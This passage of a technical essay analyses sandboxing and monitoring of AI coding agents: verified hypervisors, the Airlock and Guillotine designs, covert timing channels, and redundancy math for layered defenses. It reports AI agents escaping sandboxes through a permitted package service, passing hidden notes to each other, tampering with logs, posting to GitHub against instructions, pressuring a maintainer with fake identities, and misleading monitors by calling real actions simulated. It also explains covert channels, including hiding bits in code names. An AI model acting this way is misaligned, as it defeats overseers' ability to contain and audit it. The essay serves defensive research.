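| Network stack, to any other destination | No | Closes it if the virtual machine has no general network connection; otherwise leaves it open |
| Flaws in the simulated disk and network card, or in the program that serves the folder | No | Narrows it, if that code runs in its own compartment |
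| Flaws in the hypervisor's handling of requests | No | Closes it, for the requests the proof covers |
| Direct access to other machines' memory | No | Closes it |
| Shared hardware, such as processor caches | No | Leaves it open, though other design rules can narrow it |

Isolation closes paths that a monitor could hardly watch anyway. A malformed request to the hypervisor would not appear in the code changes that a language model reviews, and the model probably wouldn't identify it as an attack if it did. The paths left open on purpose carry commands, code and package names, which a monitor can at least read.

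The row on flaws in device code is conditional because device code is large and mostly unverified. A flaw in the program that serves the shared folder, for example, could give the agent full control of that program. If the program runs with the host's privileges, the agent then gets the whole disk. Running the program in a compartment that holds only the shared folder doesn't remove the flaw, but it limits the agent to the folder it already had and whatever else the compartment can reach.

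Requests to the package server carry information out, because the agent chooses which packages to request and when. This is easy to overlook because the company thinks of the path as a way to bring libraries in. A verified layer does not prevent this leak, so it is up to the company to read the request log or remove the need for requests.

Shared hardware is the worst case in the table because it leaves a timing channel that is neither blocked nor monitored. The proofs don't cover timing, and a monitor that reads text can't detect it.

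### Two sandboxes that stop different attacks

The network row is the most likely to surprise people who think of a virtual machine as a sealed box. *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026), published by the software company Red Hat, shows the problem with a small test that ran the same coding agent in three setups. The first put the agent in a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel and no outbound filter. The second put it in an ordinary container, a lightweight compartment that shares the host's kernel, and added OpenShell, an Nvidia tool that checks each outgoing connection against a list of approved destinations. The third combined the virtual machine and the filter.

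The testers then tried two attacks. In one, a command read the agent's stored secrets and sent them to a server the testers controlled. The other used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to alter data that other containers on the same host rely on.

| Attack | Virtual machine only | Outbound filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send secrets to an outside server | Secrets leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
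| Exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel | Blocked | Host compromised | Blocked |

A proof of isolation would not have prevented the leak in the first column, because the isolation did not fail. The command used the virtual machine's working network connection normally. A filter on that connection is a simple kind of monitor, but it can't replace the virtual machine because it relies on the kernel that the other attack exploited. Red Hat points out that that attack could in principle have altered the filter itself, since a security tool that shares a kernel with the program it guards is exposed to the same flaws.

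Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product in the test and recommends using it with OpenShell, so it had an interest in this outcome. It also picked one attack to suit each layer, and two attacks are too few to establish any rate. The testers ran the data-stealing command themselves instead of seeing whether the agent could be persuaded to run it, which is reasonable if the aim is to test the sandbox rather than the model. I expect the pattern to hold elsewhere, because it follows from how the two tools work.

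### Complete logs and slower leaks

When isolation limits an agent to channels that a separate machine records, a missing log entry is good evidence that nothing happened. A clean log is very weak evidence if the agent may have had another way out or may have edited the log. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites audits of recent incidents in which agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs to conceal what they did.

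Fewer channels also make review easier. The company's monitor only has to detect misuse of commands, code changes and package requests, rather than of every protocol that an ordinary networked machine supports. The company can test the monitor on all three.

Isolation also limits how fast data can leak. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes tolerating slow leaks, because that makes the defenses much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes more than three years. This is a strong defense for anything large, but a 20-character password leaks in about 0.03 seconds. The channel is also still too fast for people to read everything as it is sent, since it can carry roughly 100 words of English a second.

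### Airlock

The Airlock design, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, relies almost entirely on the coverage argument. It puts the agent and its tools in one virtual machine and the supervisor, the program that applies the rules and keeps the log, in another. Under its threat model, an attacker can take over everything in the agent's virtual machine, including the operating system. The host computer may also be hostile and may work with the agent.

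The two machines are *confidential virtual machines*, which means the processor and its firmware protect their memory even from the host's hypervisor. At startup, each machine gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other machine by a hash of its initial software. The firmware checks that the policies agree, sets up a block of memory that only these two machines can access, and cuts off all memory that the agent's machine shares with the host. Neither machine can change its policy afterward.

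That leaves the agent with two simulated devices, both served by the supervisor's machine:

- A socket device carries network traffic. The supervisor checks each request against a list of permitted destinations and then opens the outside connection itself. The agent holds only fake passwords and keys, and the supervisor swaps in the real ones for approved destinations.
- A file-system device provides the agent's files. Each file request that reaches the supervisor's machine has to pass a policy check there.

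The log goes to an append-only ledger on another computer, so an attacker who later takes over the supervisor's machine can't rewrite the entries already there. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger has its record. File operations don't wait, so a successful attacker could erase the last few seconds of file records. The log covers every connection, but it records the destination and not what the agent sent. It also combines the reads and writes of an open file into one record, so a monitor that judges content would need more detail than the log provides.

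No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues built their prototype, so they measured it on a small development board that imitates those features in software. They ran 12 agent tasks six times each:

| | Agent and supervisor in one virtual machine | Airlock | Airlock with the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 95.0 s |

Airlock and its ledger together add about 11% overhead. Even without the ledger, work on the machine itself took a third longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, but the agent spent most of each task waiting for the language model. Large transfers between the two machines ran at half speed or less. The overhead would probably slow a coding agent that spends hours compiling and testing more than it slowed these short tasks, and real hardware may raise or lower these figures.

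Airlock has no machine-checked proof. The supervisor's machine runs a full Linux kernel, which belongs to the trusted computing base along with the firmware and the processor. The new code that serves the two devices is about 4,500 lines, which could plausibly be proved correct, but the kernel under it is thousands of times larger. That kernel is protected mainly because the agent can reach so little of it. Some leaks also remain. The host still handles a few of the agent's accesses to device settings, so an agent and a hostile host could exchange information through them, and shared hardware poses the same problem here as in the table of paths.

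### Data centers with few exits

Two 2026 proposals apply similar ideas to whole buildings. Both mainly aim to stop outsiders from stealing a model, but the same protections also make it harder for the model to send data out.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that do little besides run trained models. The design divides the system into strict partitions and connects some of them with *data diodes*, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. Partitions that communicate use protocols with formal proofs. RAND considers the design buildable with current technology but recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use.

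A one-way link helps a monitor more than a well-guarded two-way link, because it leaves only one direction to watch. The software company could replace its package server's two-way link with a data diode and copy an entire library collection into the agent's environment. The agent would then never send a request, which would eliminate the path that the company logs but doesn't read. The company would need space to store the collection, which would always be slightly out of date. The shared folder can't use an inward-only link, because bug fixes have to come out through it.

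Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out draft requirements for resisting the most capable state attackers. ("SL5" is the highest of the security levels in an earlier RAND report.) Several of the requirements concern isolation:

- The network on which a company develops and runs its most sensitive models has no connection to outside networks.
- The models themselves stay in *weight enclaves*, isolated zones that each occupy a single site and run only approved, cryptographically signed code.
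- Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave per second.
- Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges.

The hardware limit requires no judgment, so it caps the loss even if the monitors detect nothing, provided the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. The draft doesn't yet set a figure for the limit.

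Of the four requirements, the one on experiments is the closest match for the coding agent, and it is the least specific. The draft is the strictest published standard for AI security, and it requires confinement of AI-written code, but it doesn't yet specify how strong the confinement must be or require a proof of the isolation layer around such an experiment. It lists misaligned models as a kind of insider threat but leaves measures aimed specifically at them to later versions.

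### Agents that run without a monitor

Isolation doesn't help when monitoring fails for more mundane reasons than an escape, as it often does. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. Even a perfect hypervisor would not have closed that gap. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

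The objection is right that isolation doesn't provide monitoring by itself. Isolation limits where an agent's actions can go, but an organization must separately decide to have someone watch those places. An organization that doesn't know which of its agents are monitored will gain more from finding out than from a proof of isolation.

But isolation can make this kind of gap harder to overlook, depending on where the monitor sits. If the software company's monitor only reads a copy of the traffic, it can crash, or an engineer can forget to start it, and the agent carries on without anyone noticing. If the monitor controls the only way out, the same failure stops the agent's work from arriving, and somebody complains within the hour. Airlock's ledger works like this for encrypted web connections, which can't open until the ledger has recorded them.

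With a verified kernel, the company can also use a short script to confirm that the access policy lets the agent's compartment send only to the monitor's compartment. Checking this on an ordinary network could take weeks, and the next update might change the answer.

The remaining gap is that someone could start an agent outside the arrangement, perhaps on a laptop to meet a deadline. No isolation layer can control a machine it isn't installed on. Airlock's handling of passwords partly addresses this. If only the supervisor's machine holds the real credentials, an agent running anywhere else can't log in to the company's systems, though it could still do damage with whatever is on the laptop.

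## What can get past a boundary whose proof is correct?

A proof of isolation guarantees that the coding agent can reach the package server only through the channel the company set up. It doesn't cover what the package server does with a request. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test were in a sandbox that let them reach a service of this kind. They exploited flaws in the service and used its internet connection to get out. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

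A verified hypervisor would have delivered the same requests, because the agents sent them to a permitted address over a permitted path. According to OpenAI's technical report, the service supplied software packages so that sandboxes wouldn't have to contact public registries themselves, and it needed internet access to do that. The flaws were in a commercial program outside the boundary, which had more access than the agents did. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy* when it uses its own privileges on behalf of somebody who lacks them.

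The service also let the agents communicate, because every sandbox could write to it and read from it. In May, agents working on separate tasks began leaving each other notes there. At first they used the shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages, without exploiting any flaw. When OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, the agents found another place in it to put messages. In the notation of noninterference, the policy allowed *agent ⇝ service* and *service ⇝ agent* for every agent, so any two agents could exchange information without contradicting the theorem.

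Some events in the same weeks involved a broken boundary. On July 9, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, and on July 19, other agents used a published flaw in the Linux kernel to take over a server in OpenAI's research cluster. Stronger isolation might well have stopped both takeovers. But when one of the July 9 agents tried to reach the internet directly, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and it got out through the package service instead. The July 19 break came after the Hugging Face intrusion, so it played no part in it.

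Data can leak through a permitted service even when the service has no flaw. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a leak in Claude Cowork, an office agent that runs code in a virtual machine and can connect only to approved addresses. One of these is Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. An outsider reported that instructions hidden in a document could get the agent to upload the user's files through the API to someone else's account. The sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic had treated its list of approved addresses as a set of destinations. It now treats each entry as permission for everything the agent can do at that address. It fixed this leak with a filter that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's credentials.

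The surest remedy is to remove the service, as OpenAI did in the research environment. OpenAI now runs untrusted code in virtual machines with two independent layers of network control, and isolates or replaces the services that this code can still reach. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos argued in IT Brew's *OpenAI's cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* that such a test should have no internet connection at all. That is reasonable for a hacking test. A coding agent needs its libraries, but it can get them from an offline copy.

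If a service has to stay, someone needs to watch how agents use it. OpenAI's monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, weren't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

### The 2026 incidents by cause

Companies disclosed a series of similar incidents in 2026, and most of their reports give enough detail to sort them by cause.

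| Cause | Incidents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Broken boundary | An OpenAI model found a flaw in its sandbox and posted to a public website | 1 |
| Misused permitted service | Hugging Face; the Claude Cowork leak | 2 |
| Wrong configuration | Anthropic (4), OpenAI (1), Meta (1) | 6 |
| Internet access given on purpose | A UK government test with 19 recorded events | 1 |
| Cause not stated | Google (3), developers affiliated with Alibaba (1), Anthropic (1) | 5 |

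OpenAI describes the clear case of a broken boundary in a post about models that work for long periods. It had told a model to report its results only in the company's chat system. The benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and submitted them there. OpenAI writes that earlier models would stop when they met such a limit. A proof would have prevented this if the flaw was in code that the proof covered. The Hugging Face row could also partly count as a broken boundary because of the events of July 9.

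The six configuration cases are less independent than they appear in the table, because all of them happened in tests built by one company, Irregular. In the cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models' instructions said that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were connected. OpenAI (2026) attributes its own case at Irregular to a configuration error. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports the same cause for Meta's case, and quotes Irregular as tracing it to the problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. Very few mistakes may therefore have caused all six incidents.

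A verified hypervisor would have let all of that traffic through, because the configuration allowed it. The first item on Anthropic's list of measures that could have helped is checking every route to the internet before a test starts. OpenAI adds that one check isn't enough, because later changes to a system can reopen a gap.

The government test belongs in its own row. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, had turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. Two of the 19 events involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved models from another company. The only limits were in the models' instructions, which never explained what the models could use the internet for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also separates this case from the configuration errors.

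For the last row, the Associated Press reports how Google's model got into three companies but not how it got online. *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) mentions the other two cases: a model tried to mine cryptocurrency in March, and an Anthropic model emailed one of the company's managers in April.

These numbers show only what companies looked for and published, so they can't serve as rates. Anthropic didn't find its fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. It was in a batch of transcripts that the company's first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. This kind of search looks for signs such as web addresses, so it would not find a leak through timing.

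### Timing leaks and their capacity

A processor keeps recently used data in *caches*, small memories much faster than the main one. When two virtual machines share a cache, heavy use by one pushes out the other's data, and the other's next reads take measurably longer. An untrusted agent could use these delays to send a message if a receiver in the other virtual machine is timing its reads. Given the notes on OpenAI's package service, that receiver could plausibly be another agent.

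The *capacity* of a channel is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which information can get through it reliably. Suppose the sender makes *r* yes-or-no signals per second, and the receiver misreads each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then the capacity is

*C = r × (1 − H(p))*, where *H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

If the receiver never makes a mistake, *H* is 0 and each signal carries one bit. If the receiver is wrong half the time, it is only guessing, and the capacity is 0. If the agent can signal 1,000 times a second and the receiver misreads 11% of the signals, *H*(0.11) is about 0.5, so the capacity is about 500 bits per second. Even if added noise makes the receiver misread 40% of the signals, about 29 bits per second still get through.

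A 20-character password takes up 160 bits at eight bits per character. Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, takes up about 6.5 trillion bits at two bytes per parameter. Dividing each size by the capacity gives the time a leak needs:

| Capacity | Password | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds | About 205,000 years |
| 500 bits per second | 0.32 seconds | About 410 years |
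| 1 million bits per second | 0.00016 seconds | 75 days |

In the running example, the weights aren't in the virtual machine, because only the agent's commands run there and the model runs on a separate server. The company's source code is in the shared folder, and 100 megabytes of it would take about 18 days to leak at 500 bits per second. That might be slow enough if each virtual machine lasts only a few hours and the agent can't resume the leak in the next one.

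Passwords leak too quickly for a rate limit to help, so they should be kept out of the agent's reach. Claude Cowork leaves the user's passwords on the host computer and gives the virtual machine a limited-rights token that expires when the session ends. An agent can still leak the token, but a thief would gain much less from it than from a password.

### Time protection and what it costs

The seL4 researchers defend against timing leaks with *time protection*. The kernel divides the larger, shared caches among the partitions, so that one partition can't push out another's data. Some hardware inside each core is too small to divide, so the kernel clears it whenever it switches partitions. Clearing takes longer when there is more to clear, which would itself leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before starting the next partition.

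A proof of time protection doesn't require knowing how long anything takes, which is useful because chip makers rarely publish such details. The proof treats the duration of each step as an unknown function of certain hardware state. It then shows that a partition can't affect the part of that state on which another partition's timing depends, unless the policy permits the flow. The researchers have machine-checked this argument for a general model of an operating system. Sison describes the unfinished work of extending it to seL4's own proofs.

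Even the finished theorem will assume that its list of timing-related hardware state is complete and that the processor provides a way to divide or clear everything on it. Lampson doubted in 1973 that anyone could list every channel, and modern processors have made the task harder. Clearing state at each switch also doesn't stop two programs running at the same time on different cores from competing for access to main memory.

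Each of these measures reduces the benefit of sharing hardware. A partition with a quarter of the cache can't borrow the rest while its neighbors are idle. If clearing can take up to 100 microseconds, padding every switch to that length uses 1% of the processor's time at 100 switches per second and 10% at 1,000. The operator can switch less often, but then every partition waits longer for its turn. Cloud providers make their money by sharing hardware, so they have reason to close the fastest leaks and accept some of the others. A company with one very sensitive agent can run it on its own server, where it has no neighbors.

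In *GUILLOTINE*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose redesigning the processor to run the hypervisor and the AI model on separate cores. The hypervisor has its own memory and caches, and the model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. This prevents many timing leaks between the two. The main aim is to keep a model from studying its sandbox to find a way out. The hypervisor is also simpler because it doesn't share a processor with the program it confines, and Mickens and colleagues recommend proving it correct. But two models that shared the model cores' caches could still signal to each other.

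### Faulty hardware, devices and graphics processors

A proof about software assumes that the processor behaves as its model describes. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw that let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read memory reserved for the operating system. A proof that assumed working memory protection would still have been correct, but the operating system's secrets could have leaked anyway. Stray radiation also occasionally changes a bit in memory, and in some chips a program can cause such changes by accessing its own memory in certain patterns. One wrong bit in the table that assigns memory to virtual machines could give the agent a page that belongs to another virtual machine.

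In Guillotine, the hypervisor restarts in a mode that takes the model offline if the processor reports an unexpected error or the hypervisor fails one of its own internal checks. This works only for errors that are detected, and Meltdown caused no such errors.

For everything else, Mickens and colleagues propose physical cut-offs. A mechanism can disconnect the data center's network cables, and as a last resort the operators can flood the building. A disconnected cable stays disconnected even if the hypervisor, its proof and the processor are all flawed, so this cut-off shares few causes of failure with the other layers, which makes it valuable in the sense Dung and Mai describe.

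A way to stop an experiment only helps if someone decides to use it in time. OpenAI's agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had investigated an alert, traced it to agents misusing the package service in the same kind of test, and advised against stopping. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an experiment after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

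seL4's proofs assume that devices with direct access to memory behave correctly. Guillotine instead never lets the model operate a device itself. The model leaves a request in a shared area of memory, and the hypervisor examines it, operates the device and puts the result in the same area. This prevents the model from misusing a device's direct access to memory. However, the hypervisor has to run the code for the device, and a flaw in that code would be on the hypervisor's side of the boundary.

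Graphics processors are harder to deal with because they do most of an AI model's computation. Each has its own memory, internal software and a large driver, and none of the proofs described so far covers them. The coding agent's virtual machine doesn't need one, but the server that runs the model does. Guillotine treats the graphics processor like any other device, which the model can use only through the hypervisor. This gives the operators a complete record of requests but doesn't prove that the chip carries them out correctly, and checking every request could slow the model considerably. Guillotine also depends on chip makers producing a new kind of processor, so it can't help anyone who is running agents now.

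### Signals hidden in permitted traffic

A monitor that reads the content of an agent's messages can miss information hidden in how the computer sends them. The sender chooses the values of some network protocol fields and exactly when each packet leaves, and either choice can carry a hidden message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published at Oxford, describes a gateway that would take both choices away from the sender.

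The gateway handles every packet that enters or leaves a data center. It changes each packet's timing and overwrites its free fields with random values. It also computes a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that an inspector can later use to check whether a stored copy is genuine. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

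The gateway was designed for treaties under which one country inspects another's data centers, so neither side trusts the other. If one side chose the random values, it could hide messages in them, so the two sides have to generate the values jointly. A company that wants to confine its own model could leave out joint generation, which would simplify the device.

The gateway works only if all traffic passes through it, and Cankaya and colleagues rely on physical inspection to rule out a secret radio or an extra cable. It also passes content on unchanged, so signals hidden in the content get through. If each line of a bug fix lets the coding agent choose freely between two equally good names, the agent can hide one bit per line, and 160 lines can carry the password.

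Under a treaty, inspectors would address part of this by rerunning the declared computation and comparing the output. That could expose an owner who had altered the output to smuggle something out, but not an untrusted model that chose the names itself, because the same model given the same input would choose the same names again. The gateway could also reword content while keeping its meaning. Cankaya and colleagues consider this for requests going into a model, but leave it to future research because it might make the model's answers worse.

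### Harm within granted permissions

An agent can also do harm openly, without exploiting a flaw or sending a hidden message. In July 2026, Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a case, the Associated Press reports. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Filling in web forms was part of the model's job, so an isolation policy that allowed the job would also have allowed the model to submit this tip.

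Narrower permissions help when the harmful action isn't part of the agent's job. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent harmful instructions, including one to send stored credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request seemed to come from the user, defenses that check for a conflict with the user's wishes could not detect it. A boundary that kept the agent away from the credentials, or blocked the outside address, would have prevented the leak regardless of who made the request.

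Claude Cowork applies this idea to folders, which the user can share as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. The software company could use the third setting for its source code and keep every earlier version, so that it could undo any damage. It would still have to let the agent propose changes, and some of those could be bad, so a monitor has to judge them.

Isolation can make that monitoring harder. Companies often install security software that monitors every program on a computer, but customers of Claude Cowork found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve the agent's event logs afterward, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. An operator that adds a stronger boundary may need to build a new way to monitor activity inside it.

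### Persuading the people who read the output

A confined agent's output eventually reaches people who aren't confined. In the UK test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's human maintainer into approving it. If such an attempt succeeds, the person carries out the agent's action using their own access.

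The agent often doesn't need to be persuasive to get a person's approval. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw.

A model's writing can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested several of its newer monitors on an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software on the real internet while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. Another type, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterward, missed it because the reasoning led it to treat the whole incident as simulated.

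Rate limits don't stop a model from persuading people. A 200-word message is roughly 10,000 bits, so even a channel limited to 500 bits per second can deliver it in about 20 seconds. Guillotine requires several administrators to vote on important decisions, so a model would have to persuade more than one of them, although a single good argument might work on them all. Mickens and colleagues also worry about technicians, so they want tamper-resistant hardware and regular inspections, including a search for equipment that a model had talked somebody into adding.

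Restricting the form of the output is more direct. An agent that can only approve or refuse a refund can't attach an argument to its decision, whereas a coding agent can argue for each change in its comments and explanations. The software company could remove these before a reviewer sees the code, but that would also make honest fixes harder to review.

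## How much of the total risk does a verified layer remove?

A verified layer can't stop a bad bug fix that the monitor approves, but it removes some of the coding agent's other ways to cause harm. A simple risk model, whose numbers are all illustrative, shows how much this reduces the total risk.

Let *m* be the chance that harm passes the monitor on a watched channel at some point while the agent is deployed. Let *b* be the chance that a usable unwatched path exists, meaning one that the agent can find and exploit. Suppose that either is enough for harm and that the two are independent. The company avoids harm only if the monitor holds and no such path exists, so

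total risk = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)

Engineers call this a *series system*, because it fails like a chain when any one link fails.

| | *m* = 0.10, *b* = 0.05 | *m* = 0.01, *b* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 14.5% | 5.95% |
| Cut *b* tenfold | 10.45% | 1.5% |
| Halve *m* | 9.75% | 5.5% |

With the weaker monitor, halving the miss rate *m* reduces risk more than making the isolation ten times better. With the stronger monitor, the same improvement in isolation removes three quarters of the risk, while halving *m* removes less than a tenth. Isolation helps most where monitoring is already good, because even perfect isolation leaves a total risk of *m*.

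That lesson is about the share of the risk removed. In percentage points, the tenfold cut lowers the total risk by about the same amount in both columns, 4.1 points with the weaker monitor and 4.5 with the stronger one. A company with a poor monitor still benefits from better isolation, but it can probably reduce its risk more by improving the monitor first.

Assuming independence makes little difference here. With *m* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05, the total risk is 15% if the two problems never coincide and 10% if they coincide as often as possible.

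The tenfold cut is a more doubtful assumption, because a proof covers only some of the paths that contribute to *b*. Suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points come from flaws in code that the proof covers, and the other 3 from timing leaks, configuration mistakes and permitted services. If the proof cuts the 2 points tenfold, *b* falls only to 3.2%. With the stronger monitor, the total is then 4.2% instead of 1.5%. The proof may cover an even smaller share of the real risk, because many of the 2026 incidents came from configuration mistakes. A company that wants the full tenfold cut has to fix the other paths too.

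### When harm needs two failures

The series model treats every unwatched path as silent. Some escape attempts aren't. If the agent attacks the hypervisor by typing commands, those commands go through the command interface, where the monitor can see them. Harm then requires the monitor to miss the attempt *and* the hypervisor to have a flaw. (Such attacks look nothing like a bad bug fix, so the monitor's miss rate has to be measured separately for them.)

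In the same system, one kind of harm can require two failures and another only one. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) analyzes a motor controller that sends each message over three encrypted channels and takes a majority vote. An attacker has to break two channels to forge a command but only one to read the messages. If each channel has an independent 1% chance of being broken, the risk of forgery is about 0.03% and the risk of a leak is about 3%. Similarly, a second monitor makes it harder for the coding agent to deliver a bad fix, but it puts the company's source code on one more machine that could leak it.

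When harm requires two layers to fail, multiplying their failure rates gives the probability of harm only if the layers fail independently. They rarely do, because some situations are hard for every layer.

Suppose 90% of attacks are easy, and both layers always stop them. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses one in ten of those, whether or not the other layer stops them. Each layer then misses 1% of all attacks. Of the hard attacks, 1% get past both layers, which is 0.1% of all attacks. That is ten times the 0.01% we would get by multiplying the layers' overall miss rates. The product is too low because any attack that gets past one layer must be a hard one, so the other layer's chance of missing it is 10% rather than 1%.

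The general formula adds a correction to the product:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *θ*<sub>A</sub> is A's chance of failing on a particular attack, and the covariance measures how much the attacks likely to defeat one layer are also likely to defeat the other. In the example it is 0.09%, nine times the product. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply this formula to pairs of programs that detect intruders. They note that in some experiments on software reliability the covariance was much larger than the product. The covariance can also be negative, if each layer tends to be strong against the attacks that the other is weak against.

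Experiments have repeatedly found that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In 1986, Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 programmers write the same missile-defense program without communicating, and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which produced 48 programs. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million random tests, where independence predicts about 115. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

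Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, while a group of three that voted failed on 131. So a second layer can still help, even though the covariance makes the product of the individual failure rates unreliable.

Software that checks AI agents shows the same effect. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language models that judge whether an agent's proposed action is dangerous. Two of these judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of those actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. When one of the judges was combined with a set of fixed rules, only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

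Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would perform equally well. Pairs of judges performed as well as 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge performed as well as 1.8 to 2.1. There were too few data to establish that the rules and the judges fail independently, and no attacker was adapting to either. The rules missed about half of the dangerous actions in an area they weren't written for, so a layer can be weak even if it fails independently of the others. Even so, the result supports Dung and Mai's case for combining layers that work very differently.

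### A bound for a layer that may be perfect

If the second layer is simple enough, there is a way to multiply probabilities after all. Littlewood and Rushby developed it in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two systems there can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail at most one in 1,000 times when it has to act. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and it doesn't depend on software.

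For the simple system, an assessor can ask whether it contains any fault that could ever cause a critical failure, rather than how often it fails. The probability that it does is its *probability of imperfection*. A system without such a fault is "perfect" in this sense and will never have a critical failure, however long it runs.

Call the complex system A and the simple one B. The derivation takes three lines:

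P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

= *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

The first line holds because B can fail only if it is imperfect. It is also pessimistic, since it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does. The second line, which is the important one, holds because B's faults existed before the occasion arose and are the same on every occasion, so learning that B is imperfect doesn't suggest that this occasion was a hard one. Learning that B *failed* on this occasion would suggest that, and would make A's failure more likely.

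*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) compares this to drawing a ball from each of two urns. The first urn has a ball for every situation A might face, and the ball is black if A fails in that situation. The second has a ball for every version of B that the same kind of team could have built by the same process, and the ball is black if that version is imperfect. If we know the share of black balls in each urn, we learn nothing about a draw from one by drawing from the other.

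For Sizewell B, a 1% chance that the secondary system is imperfect would give a bound of 0.001 × 0.01, or one failure in 100,000. The method is attractive because random testing takes too long to support claims below about one failure in 10,000. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) cites an estimate that testing software to the standard aircraft require would take 114,000 years.

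In AI control, the language-model monitor is the complex part and the isolation layer is the simple one. If the monitor misses 10% of escape attempts and the isolation layer has a 1% chance of being imperfect, a single random attempt has at most a 0.1% chance of succeeding.

An ordinary hypervisor gains nothing from this bound. It almost certainly contains at least one serious flaw, so its probability of imperfection is close to 1, and the bound is simply the monitor's miss rate. This undervalues it, because a flaw that takes years to find is much better than one that takes an afternoon. (The *b* of the series model is smaller for the same reason: it counts only paths that the agent can find and use.)

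### A shared cause sets a floor

The derivation assumes that *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are known. In practice assessors have only beliefs about them, and these can be linked. If the primary system fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both systems. Littlewood and Rushby put all such suspicions into a third parameter, *C*, the probability of a shared fault that makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. Then:

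P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>

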